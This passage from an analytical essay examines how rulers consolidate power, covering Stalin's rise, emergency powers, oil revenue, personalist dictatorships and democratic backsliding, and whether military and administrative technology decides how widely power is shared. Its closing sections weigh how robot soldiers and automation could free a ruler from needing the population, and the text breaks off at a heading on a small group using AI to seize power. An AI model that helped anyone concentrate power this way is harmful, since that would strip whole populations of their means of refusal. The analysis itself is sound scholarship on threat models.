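Stalin's rise began in April 1922, when the Central Committee of the Communist Party made him general secretary. Michigan State University's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* describes the post as managerial, created to supervise staff and enforce decisions. The party had already suppressed its competitors, and in 1921 it had banned organised factions among its own members.

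The secretaries' office assigned and transferred party officials. Souvarine, a former communist who wrote an early biography of Stalin, remarked that in so vast a country "disgrace or advancement was a matter of a few kilometres". Provincial party secretaries influenced the choice of delegates to the party congress, which elected the Central Committee. The Central Committee elected the general secretary and the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body. As general secretary, Stalin could therefore help the careers of people who helped choose the committee that could dismiss him.

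All of this was within the party's rules, and Stalin's colleagues had several chances to stop him. In January 1923 Lenin, who was seriously ill, dictated a note recommending that the party remove Stalin as general secretary. Leading members heard it in May 1924, after Lenin's death. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev defended Stalin because they feared Leon Trotsky more, and Stalin kept the post. They had turned against him by the party congress of December 1925, where they lost by 559 votes to 65. Nikolai Bukharin helped Stalin defeat them, and Stalin removed Bukharin from the Politburo in 1929. Each of these men had wanted Stalin's help against someone else when Stalin could still have been dismissed.

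It is uncertain how much of this Stalin owed to appointments. Harris (2009), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, calls the sources of his power "much described and little studied". The 1925 vote only partly fits the usual explanation. Leningrad's delegates voted with Zinoviev, who ran the party there, so other leaders could also build a following through appointments. Provincial secretaries also had their own reasons to back Stalin, who protected them from local critics, and many party members liked his plans for rapid industrialisation.

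Stalin never acquired a formal office of dictator. Archontology's *USSR* records that the congresses of 1925 and 1934 created no supreme post, and that after 1934 the Central Committee stopped reconfirming his title, which it had done after every congress from 1922 to 1930. The committee could still formally have dismissed him as a secretary, but he now controlled the secret police, who arrested and shot most of its members in 1937 and 1938. Nikita Khrushchev later put the number at 98 of the 139 members and candidates elected in 1934. The committee itself had approved many of their expulsions. Stalin replaced them easily because the party had trained many younger officials, who owed their promotion to the purge.

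Stalin died of a stroke in 1953, still in power. The Central Committee had kept its formal right to dismiss its leader, and in 1964 Leonid Brezhnev and his allies used that right to remove Khrushchev.

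## Which mechanisms of consolidation recur, and what has stopped them?

Augustus, Stalin and the elector of Brandenburg ruled under very different institutions, but all three found revenue that nobody could withhold and bought off or removed their rivals. The table compares fourteen cases on these two mechanisms and five others. In the first nine, somebody ended up with power that few people could check, while in the last five, other people kept the means to refuse or used them in time. "Disputed" means specialists disagree or the evidence is too thin to decide. A temporary command includes emergency powers.

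| Case | Temporary command made permanent | Revenue that needs no consent | Armed force loyal to a person | Rivals divided or absorbed | Exit closed | Control of records and information | Claim to legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carneiro's war leader | present | disputed | present | disputed | disputed | absent | present |
| Congolese militias | absent | present | disputed | disputed | absent | present | disputed |
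| Qin | absent | present | disputed | present | present | present | present |
| Brandenburg | present | present | present | present | disputed | disputed | present |
| Denmark | absent | present | disputed | present | present | absent | present |
| France under Louis XIV | absent | disputed | present | present | disputed | disputed | present |
| Rome, Sulla to Augustus | present | present | present | present | disputed | disputed | present |
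| Germany under Hitler | present | present | present | present | disputed | present | present |
| Soviet Union under Stalin | absent | present | present | present | present | present | present |
| First *lugals* in Iraq | disputed | absent | absent | absent | disputed | present | present |
| Police of the Plains hunts | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | present |
| Arminius | disputed | absent | present | absent | absent | absent | disputed |
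| England after 1688 | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | present |
| Poland-Lithuania | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | present |

Revenue without consent and the division of rivals best distinguish the nine consolidations from the last five cases. Each is present in seven of the nine and in none of the five. A claim to legitimacy hardly distinguishes them, since English kings and buffalo police had one too. A temporary command became permanent in only four of the nine consolidations, so this is one route among several.

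The table does not show what caused what. The Danish king, for example, could tax without consent because he had already taken absolute power.

A more basic flaw in a list of successful rulers is that it leaves out the leaders who failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 ambitious leaders try to seize power, 80 of them have armed followers, and one in ten succeeds whether or not he has followers. Eight of the ten winners had armed followers, so a historian who studied only the winners would think that followers were nearly essential. Studying the 90 losers as well would correct this impression, because 72 of them, the same 80%, also had armed followers.

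Adding a few famous failures such as Arminius to the successful cases helps, but it still leaves out leaders who never tried because they expected to fail. If a restraint deters everyone, there are no failed coups to count. Data that cover many countries year by year are better evidence because they include the years when no one attempted a takeover.

### Emergency powers

The share of countries with constitutional rules for emergencies rose from about 70% at the end of the Second World War to about 90% by 2000, according to *Contracting for Catastrophe*. These rules usually let the government bypass parliament and suspend some civil rights until the danger has passed.

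Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A usual risk of 4% a year, for example, would rise to 7%. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%, so the estimate depends on the details of the analysis.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. A government that already wants to weaken its opponents has more reason to declare an emergency. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports that states that were already becoming less democratic were more likely to announce that they were suspending human rights treaty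 obligations. Yet the announcements had mitigating effects, possibly because they committed governments to a limited and temporary suspension. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay on how terrorist attacks harm democracies, treats emergency powers as one of three possible routes and tentatively gives more weight to the growth of the state's security apparatus and to the damage that attacks do to political debate.

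Natural disasters offer a cleaner test of emergency powers because governments cannot stage them. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) studied disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and how much power it gained by doing so. Basic rights suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier. When disasters affected similar numbers of people, more died in countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency power.

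Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that some governments use disasters as a pretext to expand their power. Rafael Trujillo declared martial law in the Dominican Republic and imposed emergency taxes after a hurricane in the early 1930s, and he dominated the country for three decades. However, constitutions are not randomly assigned to countries, so badly run states may both grant their governments wide powers and have houses that collapse in disasters.

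Most leaders who use emergency powers do not have to break the law. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) identified 115 unlawful declarations among 853 emergency declarations. Autocratic governments were more likely to violate the constitution. So were governments that needed the approval of a second chamber, perhaps because some of them could not get it and declared an emergency anyway. Constitutional rules seem to matter somewhat even in largely autocratic countries. *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2022) found that governments increased repression more after terrorist attacks where the constitution gave them more discretion.

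A temporary measure can also prepare the way for a permanent one. In India, emergency measures followed by a constitutional change effectively ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in 2018–2019, according to the Israel Democracy Institute.

An emergency may also reveal powers that a government already had. In *Crises reveal centralisation*, Schubert (2023) points out that many governments took control of much of the economy in the Second World War and sharply restricted daily life during the pandemic. He thinks that in normal times liberal ideas restrain governments more than weakness does. If he is right, we can infer little about how much a government could do from its country's everyday freedoms, and the restraint depends on what officials and citizens consider an emergency.

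### Oil and the ruler's need for taxpayers

A government that owns oil wells can pay its soldiers without persuading anyone to pay taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and other differences. He suggested that their governments could spend oil money on patronage and police, and could keep taxes low, so that people had less reason to demand a say.

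Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil producers differ from other countries in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, with some data going back to 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. Countries generally did not, and in many of their tests they became slightly more democratic.

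Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross split Haber and Menaldo's data at about 1980 and found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely only in the later period. This makes sense, since oil can free a ruler from relying on taxes only if he receives the money. The result would be more convincing if somebody had predicted the break before seeing the data.

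Kevin Tsui used oil discoveries, which depend partly on luck, to study how oil affects democracy. In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) he estimated that a discovery of 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with and far larger than most discoveries, leaves a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its trend three decades later.

The political scientists Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes compared each country with itself over time in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015). They found that more oil income lowered a dictatorship's risk of losing power to another autocratic group, but did not clearly lower the chance of democratisation. More oil income was also associated with higher military spending. This fits Svolik's finding that it is mostly insiders who overthrow dictators. There is currently better evidence that oil helps dictatorships keep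 their soldiers and allies content than that it causes dictatorship.

### How dictators gain power over their own allies

In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz drew on data about 280 dictatorial regimes between 1946 and 2010. For each year, they checked for eight signs that the leader held power personally instead of sharing it with a party or a group of officers. These signs included controlling the security service himself, choosing who sat on the party's leading committee, promoting officers for loyalty and creating an armed force outside the regular army. The resulting score can change during one man's rule, so it can show when his allies lost control of him.

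Leaders gained more personal power where the people who had seized power with them were divided. A united group of officers can threaten to remove a leader, so he has to keep his bargain with all of them. If they are split into factions, he can reward one for helping him against another, as Stalin did with Zinoviev and Bukharin. This finding supports the pattern in the table and is stronger evidence than the table, because the data include dictators who never escaped their colleagues' control.

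The scores still rest on researchers' readings of history. Someone who knows that a dictator ruled for thirty years may be quicker to conclude that he controlled appointments in his third year. A private army also counts towards the score, so nobody can use the score to test whether private armies make leaders more powerful.

Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright calculated in *The Global Rise of Personalized Politics* (2017) that strongmen of this kind ran 23% of dictatorships in 1988 and about 40% some decades later. Their regimes are less likely than other dictatorships to become democracies and more likely to end violently. A leader who has no party or army command to return to has good reason to fear losing office.

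### Elected leaders who weaken the checks on them

Over the past 25 years, democracies have typically declined because an elected government removed the limits on its own power, often by legal means. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) track this decline for the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which asks thousands of experts to rate their countries' institutions. They counted 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2025.

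Government censorship of the media had become substantially worse in 32 of the 44, and repression of civic organisations in 30. Election authorities had lost independence in 25, and legislatures had become less likely to investigate the government in 20. These figures cover military regimes such as Burkina Faso's as well as elected leaders, but they suggest that controlling information is an even more common step than disabling parliament.

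Hungary's score on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025, the largest decline among previously stable countries, while Viktor Orbán's government weakened the checks on itself and restricted the press. In El Salvador, the congress controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party replaced the judges of the highest court. Bukele then won a second term in 2024 although the constitution banned immediate re-election, and the congress abolished presidential term limits the following year. El Salvador still had a constitution and a court. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) uses the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability procedures that nobody meaningfully enforces.

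The United States is the most disputed case. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy. Their measure of how far Congress constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, though their measures of elections stayed stable. V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, says in El País' *EE UU pierde el estatus de democracia liberal* (2026) that Donald Trump suppressed democratic institutions in one year, whereas Orbán needed about four and the leaders of Turkey and India about ten.

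Stelter (2026), in *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow*, reports that V-Dem links the fall in constraints to Republican control of Congress. A Congress that chooses to support a president can still oppose him later, unlike Kuwait's parliament, which the emir suspended indefinitely in 2024.

V-Dem's experts may become more pessimistic as the news does. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng examined facts that need less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. Their indicators could miss a government that weakens courts and broadcasters while elections remain competitive, so their findings and V-Dem's are partly compatible. Some conservative critics dismiss V-Dem because a foundation created by George Soros is among its many funders,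 but this is a less serious objection.

Nord and colleagues also state that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than survive. Of the 44 countries, 28 began as democracies and 15 of those no longer were. But this list is also selected, because countries drop off it when they recover, as South Korea has, or when their decline is complete, as in Russia. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies had joined the list only in the last two years. Among ten countries that were recovering from an earlier decline, five had remained democracies throughout and three had quickly become democracies again. V-Dem's researchers found that the first election after a decline began was often decisive, so it would be important that opponents can still campaign and reach voters by then.

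### Commanders who gave up their powers

Romans told the story of Cincinnatus, a farmer whom the Senate made dictator in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army. The historian Livy, writing more than four centuries later, says that Cincinnatus won and resigned on the sixteenth day, well short of the six-month limit. Much of this is probably legend, but its popularity shows that Romans expected a dictator to step down once his task was done. The early republic appointed many dictators, and none became a permanent ruler. The soldiers of that period were mostly farmers on short campaigns near home. They had fields to return to and did not depend on their commander for land in the way that Sulla's and Caesar's veterans later did.

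George Washington's resignation is much better documented. In March 1783, unpaid officers of the Continental Army, camped at Newburgh, New York, discussed refusing to disband until Congress met their demands. Washington talked them out of it, and in December he returned his commission to Congress.

Washington's own choice mattered, but a general who chose otherwise would have had trouble paying his troops. Congress had no power to tax, and each of the thirteen states had its own revenue and militia, so there was no single treasury to capture. Octavian, by contrast, had his own money and could march on one city. Congress's poor finances had also angered the officers. An assembly that controls the money can deny funds to a coup, but it can also provoke one by not paying the army.

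### Officials and soldiers who refused

In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German official, and General Walther von Lüttwitz took Berlin with a brigade of irregular soldiers. The army's leaders would not fire on them, and the elected government fled. But most senior civil servants refused to work for Kapp, and the central bank refused to release money to him without a proper signature. A general strike stopped transport and power, and Kapp gave up within five days.

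The refusals worked because Kapp had no other income and no lawful title to his office. Thirteen years later Hitler had a lawful title, so officials could obey him without breaking any rule. With some six million Germans unemployed, a general strike would also have been much harder to organise. A bank's refusal does little once a ruler can collect money by force, as the elector of Brandenburg did with his soldiers.

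Two Peruvian presidents, Alberto Fujimori and Pedro Castillo, tried to dissolve Congress unlawfully, and only Fujimori succeeded. He lacked a majority in Congress and dissolved it in April 1992. The army supported him, opinion polls showed that most Peruvians approved, and he stayed in power until 2000. Castillo announced the dissolution of Congress in December 2022, shortly before it was due to vote on removing him. The armed forces and police declared that they would not support him, Congress removed him within hours, and his own police escort detained him. The presidents differed in popularity as well as in military support, so the comparison cannot show how much each factor mattered. Officers may have refused to support Castillo partly because they could see that few people would defend him.

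A congress that defeats a president can itself concentrate power. Nord and colleagues count Peru among the countries becoming less democratic and note that some scholars blame its congress.

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all members demands it, so at least 151 of the 300 had to reach the chamber and vote to end it. By about one in the morning, 190 had got into the building, some by climbing the fence. All of them voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party, and he lifted it before dawn.

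Commanders later testified that Yoon had told them to drag the members out, which he denied. The soldiers moved slowly and did not shoot at the crowd that had gathered to block them. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it said the Assembly had had time to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted half-heartedly. The legal rule therefore depended on members getting inside, which in turn depended on people being slow to carry out orders. In Berlin in 1933, by contrast, arrests had kept many opponents of the Enabling Act from voting.

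Singh argues that officers side with whoever they expect to win. If so, an early, public refusal matters more than a late one. Koreans could follow the night's events live on television and their phones, so soldiers and politicians could see that others were resisting. Yoon's decree put the media under military control, but he never enforced that provision.

### Information and exit

Bribery records from Fujimori's Peru give an unusual measure of what independent information can be worth to a ruler's opponents. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Fujimori's intelligence service, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels, and kept receipts and videos. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido studied these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) and found that he typically paid a channel owner about a hundred times what he paid a judge or politician. He paid one channel five times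 what he paid all the opposition politicians together.

McMillan and Zoido concluded from the bribes Montesinos paid that television was the strongest check on the government. The bribes may overstate its importance, because rich owners are expensive to bribe and he needed every major channel, so each could demand more, whereas he needed only enough politicians for a majority. But in September 2000 a small cable channel that he had not bribed broadcast a video of him paying a congressman, and Fujimori lost power within about two months. This check depended on at least one outlet's owner refusing his bribes.

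The ability to leave has also restrained rulers since dissatisfied villagers could move away through the forest. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and tens of thousands left. Demonstrations grew in East Germany, and its government opened the wall in November. Leaving had become possible only because Hungary allowed it. A ruler may also welcome departures if the people who go are mainly his opponents. In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people leave by boat from the port of Mariel, and Fidel Castro's government survived.

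## Has military and administrative technology decided how widely power is shared?

Kapp needed clerks and railwaymen, and Yoon needed soldiers willing to drag politicians out of a building. If better weapons or records reduce the number of people a ruler needs, fewer people can refuse him. Some scholars think technology largely explains why some societies shared power widely and others did not.

The argument that technology decides how widely power is shared has two steps. First, technology determines how many people a ruler needs to win wars and produce wealth. Second, those people can then demand a share of power. The second step is less certain, because people who are easy to replace, or who cannot refuse as a group, have little to bargain with, and a ruler may satisfy them with pay or land instead of a say in decisions.

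### Andreski's ratio

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski developed the military side of this argument in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) quotes his view that military organisation shapes society "mainly by determining the distribution of naked power". His best-known measure is the military participation ratio, the share of the population that fights. He expected a high ratio to narrow the gap between social classes and a low ratio to widen it.

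Suppose a kingdom has 10,000 farming households (all figures here are invented). Each can spare enough to equip and feed one foot soldier, while a mounted knight takes the surplus of 20 households, so the king can have 10,000 foot soldiers or 500 knights. If a knight is worth 30 foot soldiers in battle, the knights are worth 15,000, and the king does best with a small warrior class that lives off everyone else. If a new infantry weapon reduces a knight's worth to 10 foot soldiers, the knights are worth only 5,000, and the king would be stronger if he armed the farmers.

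A ruler may still prefer knights, because armed farmers can rebel. Andreski distinguished the military participation ratio that would make a state strongest from the one its rulers choose, which may be lower for this reason. He also expected power to be more concentrated where attackers have the advantage over defenders, and thought growing armies tend to put people under a single command. A high ratio could therefore make people more equal in wealth and more obedient. Qin fits this prediction, since its farmers gained land and rank by fighting but never got an assembly.

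### Chariots, spears and oars

From about 1700 BC, armies in the Near East fought with light chariots, which required skilled carpenters, trained horses and drivers with plenty of time to practise. Clay tablets from Knossos, in Crete, record the palace issuing chariots and armour to individual men. Because chariots were expensive, they apparently favoured a small elite. But Egypt had already been a centralised monarchy for some 1,500 years before its kings had them.

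Greek cities came to rely on hoplites, heavy infantrymen who bought their own shields and spears. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that horsemen dominated the first Greek governments after the kings, and that more people gained a share in government as the infantry became stronger. The poor, however, could not afford to equip themselves as hoplites. In Sparta, whose hoplites were the most feared in Greece, the citizens used their military strength to suppress the helots, the unfree farmers who fed them.

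Poorer Athenians served as rowers on triremes, the standard Greek warships, which each needed 170 of them. In the fifth century BC, an anonymous critic of democracy, now called Pseudo-Xenophon, conceded that it was fair for the Athenian poor to have more than the rich, because they rowed the ships that made the city powerful. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) cites this as the earliest known version of the theory.

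Events in Athens in 411 BC support the idea that military technology affects how widely power is shared. A group of wealthy Athenians overthrew the democracy while much of the fleet was at the island of Samos. The crews rejected the new government and elected their own generals, and the oligarchs fell within months. The next government limited full political rights to about five thousand men who could provide their own arms, which excluded most rowers. Athens restored full democracy in 410 BC, after the fleet won a major victory.

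But Cleisthenes introduced the main institutions of Athenian democracy in about 508 BC, some 25 years before Athens built its large fleet. Corinth also had a strong navy but remained an oligarchy. The regime in a smaller city could depend more on its powerful neighbours than on its own soldiers. Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?* points out that democracies multiplied in Greece when Athens was powerful, while Spartan power spread oligarchy.

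Rome is a difficult case for any theory based on weapons alone, because heavy infantry won its wars both under the Republic and under Augustus. By Augustus's time, however, paid professionals had replaced the farmer-soldiers, and they made up less than 1% of the empire's population. The participation ratio, meaning the share of the population that serves in the military, therefore explains the shift from republic to one-man rule better than the type of weapon does.

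### Knights and muskets

The historian Lynn White argued in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that the stirrup made armoured horsemen so effective that Frankish rulers gave land to mounted warriors in return for service. He estimated that one man's equipment cost about as much as twenty oxen. Other historians have disputed much of this, including when the Franks adopted stirrups and how much difference stirrups made. The expense of mounted warfare is less disputed, and it meant that few people in a farming society could fight on horseback. On the Mongolian steppe, where ordinary herders owned horses, most men could. Cavalry was therefore compatible with either a low or a high participation ratio, even if, as the Seshat data suggest, it helped states to grow.

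In 1302 Flemish townsmen fighting on foot defeated French knights at Courtrai, and craft guilds gained a share in the government of several Flemish towns. Swiss infantry, many of them from communities with open-air assemblies, repeatedly beat Habsburg knights. These cases fit the theory well, but they were exceptions. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026) revives the theory, and one reader of the essay objected that pikes, longbows and gunpowder had clearly ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500 without bringing democracy. Except briefly in revolutionary France, no large European state let most men vote until the nineteenth century.

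Meanwhile, kings hired infantry or conscripted the poor, and drilled them under officers who depended on the crown. The musket was therefore compatible with absolute monarchy as long as the king could pay for enough musketeers and control them. Cannon also helped kings destroy the castles of rebellious lords, which fits Andreski's prediction about attack and defence.

### Railways and the mass army

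A defender of the theory can reply that firearms alone did not make rulers need a large share of the population. Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the surrounding land. Napoleon's troops moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. An army of millions was therefore impossible, however many people were willing to join.

Onorato and colleagues tested this explanation with data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table shows averages for the years when these countries were at war.

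| Century | Average size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

France made the first significant military use of railways in 1859. After that year, the great powers' wartime forces were larger by about two million on average, and the share of the population serving in them was about two percentage points higher. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops, or between 32,000 and 35,000 after adjusting for population, income and other factors. The French Revolution of 1789 made no comparable difference across the great powers, and the version of the study published in 2014 repeats this finding. France's own army grew from a previous peak of 364,000 in 1747 to 732,000 in 1794, but in the First World War it exceeded five million,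 over 15% of the population.

Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting war often nationalised railways but, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. This is some evidence against the possibility that governments built more railways because they wanted large armies. They also compared the British army, which trains could supply, with the navy, which gained much less from them. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by slightly more than 150% and the army by 1,231%. Trench warfare may account for part of this difference.

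After about 1970, the share of the population serving in wartime forces fell by two percentage points, which Onorato and colleagues attribute to missiles and other weapons that strike accurately from a distance. The link with missiles disappears when they leave out both world wars, which weakens the evidence for this explanation.

The study provides good evidence for the first step of the theory, that technology affects how many soldiers a state uses. It does not test whether the soldiers gained power in return. In some countries the timing suggests that they did. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, and campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle" before most men gained the vote in 1909. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and in 1918 extended the vote from about 60% of men to nearly all men.

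Elsewhere, people gained the vote without a mass army. Most American states had dropped property requirements for white male voters by the 1850s, when the regular army had fewer than 20,000 men, though white men were also liable for militia service. Women in New Zealand gained the vote in 1893 without serving as soldiers. Under Stalin, the Soviet Union fielded one of the largest armies in history without becoming a democracy. A mass army was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for democracy.

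### Did political inclusion create the armies?

Sharing power more widely may also help a state raise an army, since people who have a stake in their country may be more willing to fight for it. Revolutionary France had abolished noble privileges and held an election in which most men could vote before it called on the whole nation to fight in August 1793. According to HistoryNet, this *levée en masse* was incomplete and temporary, but its idea of public service prepared the way for later mass armies.

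Onorato and colleagues found that democracies had about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in the armed forces during wars than other countries did. Literacy, which they used as a rough measure of nationalism, made little difference by itself but was associated with larger armies where railways were extensive. People may have been willing to serve in larger numbers before governments could feed them.

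Rulers sometimes made political promises to get soldiers. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, reformers there abolished serfdom and made military punishments less brutal, partly so that subjects would fight willingly. In May 1815, with Napoleon back in power, King Frederick William III promised a national representative body. Napoleon lost at Waterloo the following month, and the king never kept his promise. The Prussians had bargaining power while he needed them, but they had no institution that could hold him to his word once the war was over.

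A government can also persuade people to fight without sharing power. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) presents work by the economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni. They argue that when mass conscript armies replaced mercenaries, elites provided more public goods, took less for themselves and tried to make the population more uniform through nation-building. Schools that teach loyalty could reduce the concessions a government has to make.

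Soldiers did not all receive the same reward. Yagil Levy, who studies the military and society, uses "convertibility" to mean a group's ability to turn the power it gains from military service into rights and other benefits in civilian life. He treats the participation ratio as only one of five influences on convertibility. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War, but India got only limited self-government in 1919. Black American veterans returned from both world wars to states that still prevented most black citizens from voting. A ruler who needs a group's soldiers can still refuse the group political equality if other people help him enforce the refusal.

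### Rulers who could count the harvest

Assemblies existed long before mass armies. In Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), Stasavage, who co-wrote the railway study, says early democracy seems to have emerged independently in a wide variety of societies, including the Huron of North America. He defines early democracy as government in which leaders have to consult councils or assemblies, even if many people have no voice in them.

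Stasavage argues in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) that rulers shared power because they often did not know what their subjects produced. Suppose a district harvests 100 units in a good year and 60 in a bad one, both are equally likely, and farmers will flee if left with less than 50. A ruler who knows the harvest can take 50 in good years and 10 in bad ones, an average of 30. If he does not know it, he can safely take only 10. Accurate information is therefore worth 20 a year to him, which gives him good reason to share power with a local council that can provide it. But if he can hire surveyors and clerks to measure the harvest for 5, he no longer needs the council.

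Writing, land surveys and a bureaucracy could all help rulers collect revenue without asking a council. Stasavage's examples include the early caliphs, who came from an Arabian society with a tradition of consultation. When they conquered Iraq in the seventh century, they took over a Persian tax system, based on land surveys, that let them do this. China's rulers built a powerful bureaucracy early. European kings had much weaker administrations, which Stasavage thinks is why so many of them had to summon assemblies.

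It matters whether an assembly or a bureaucracy develops first, because a well-established assembly may be able to control a bureaucracy that develops later. England built an efficient tax administration after 1688, but Parliament decided what it could collect. In China the bureaucracy came first, and no national assembly could supervise it.

This theory fits Qin better than France, where Louis XIV ruled without a national assembly even though he had few officials of his own. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Shang Yang's registers strengthened the duke of Qin, but a weaker duke could not have imposed them. RealClearBooks' *The Autocratic Challenge to Democracy* (2020) praises Stasavage for not treating democracy as inevitable, but complains that he sometimes tilts the evidence in its favour.

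### Conditions that may not last

If rulers shared power because they needed people, they could take it back once they no longer need them. Garfinkel (2021) observes in *Is democracy a fad?* that dictatorship was the normal form of government for most of the five thousand years since states appeared, while democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Other trends, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece, have lasted a couple of centuries and then reversed.

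He combines this with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who explain democratisation by comparing what elites would lose by accepting it with what they would lose by resisting it. In a farming society, the rich own land, which voters could easily divide among themselves. Factories are harder to divide, and industrialists can build them elsewhere. Industrialists also benefit from tax-funded schools because they need educated workers. Meanwhile, workers in cities can gather in large crowds, strikes disrupt long supply chains, and armies need many recruits. Industrialisation therefore makes democracy less threatening to elites, while making it riskier for them to refuse it. Acemoglu and Robinson add that people demand lasting political rights because promises of better treatment are hard to trust, as the Prussians discovered after 1815.

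Garfinkel argues that full automation would remove most of these incentives. Strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force if machines did the work, and machines might suppress protests. Most people might depend on welfare payments, which would give them reason to vote for radical redistribution and give the rich more reason to prevent it. Assuming that people still exist and largely govern themselves in a thousand years, he first estimated an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of them will live in democracies than today. He later lowered the estimate to 65% and called the number mostly made up.

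If the historical comparison includes the egalitarian foragers whom Boehm studied, autocracy is the recent development. Garfinkel acknowledges that automation might also help democracy, because a much richer elite could afford to share more and machines could protect elections from interference.

*Why Democracies Survive*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, uses evidence from 1920 to 2019 to argue that economic development and party competition make democracies sturdier than they look. It also says that new autocracies are unlikely without favourable material conditions. Wealth may protect democracy in itself, or it may have done so only because rich economies needed educated workers. The evidence cannot distinguish these explanations, because rich economies needed such workers throughout that century. If the second explanation is right, the findings are much less reassuring.

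### Riflemen and robots

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* applies the theory to war. It accepts that modern weapons have so far favoured governments with broad support, because only a country whose people believe in its system can supply enough of such expensive weapons. It suggests this may change as wars come to depend on good information and mass-produced smart weapons. A government could then produce weapons without popular support, and robot soldiers might follow orders that people would refuse. Rulers have often policed a population with men from another ethnic group, who had less sympathy for it. Autonomous weapons could provide a similarly unsympathetic force on a much larger scale.

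The war in Ukraine does not yet show this. As one reader replied, drones and infantry fight together there, and both sides copy each other's innovations. In January 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had 880,000 people in its forces, between 2% and 3% of its population, similar to the French share in 1794. Another reader argued that power depends on whether the decisive fighters are a large class of skilled people. If they are young engineers who fly drones, a government has to win them over, but if a few AI executives control the decisive systems, the government may need only those executives and their staff.

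The most detailed criticism in the replies is that drones can destroy an army, but holding territory requires the people there to accept the government. Insurgents can sabotage mines, roads and power lines, and a government that cannot persuade them has to keep fighting. The critic thinks the same applies at home, where a large protest can force a government either to make concessions or to carry out something like an occupation of its own country.

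Defenders of the essay answered that this assumes the ruler needs the population. If robots can guard mines and factories and build more robots, he may not care whether anyone works for him or considers him legitimate. The critic replied that no practical number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace them. Another reader said the disagreement depended on whether the ruler would be willing to do so.

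There is little historical reason to assume that every ruler would hold back from mass violence. In February 1944 Stalin deported nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush to Central Asia within a few weeks, using about 100,000 troops, any of whom could in principle have refused. Rulers have usually also wanted living subjects to tax, but this restrains them less when their wealth comes from elsewhere, as it did with coltan in Congo, although the armed groups there still needed miners. The critic's argument is therefore sound for a ruler who depends on local workers or is unwilling to use mass violence, but much weaker for one with neither limitation.

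Another reply is that extreme centralisation may not last, because its rulers suppress bad news, have to delegate to subordinates who can turn on them, and eventually die. These weaknesses have ended many dictatorships. But a successor who inherits the same machines would need the population as little as the previous ruler did.

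## Could a small group use AI to seize power?

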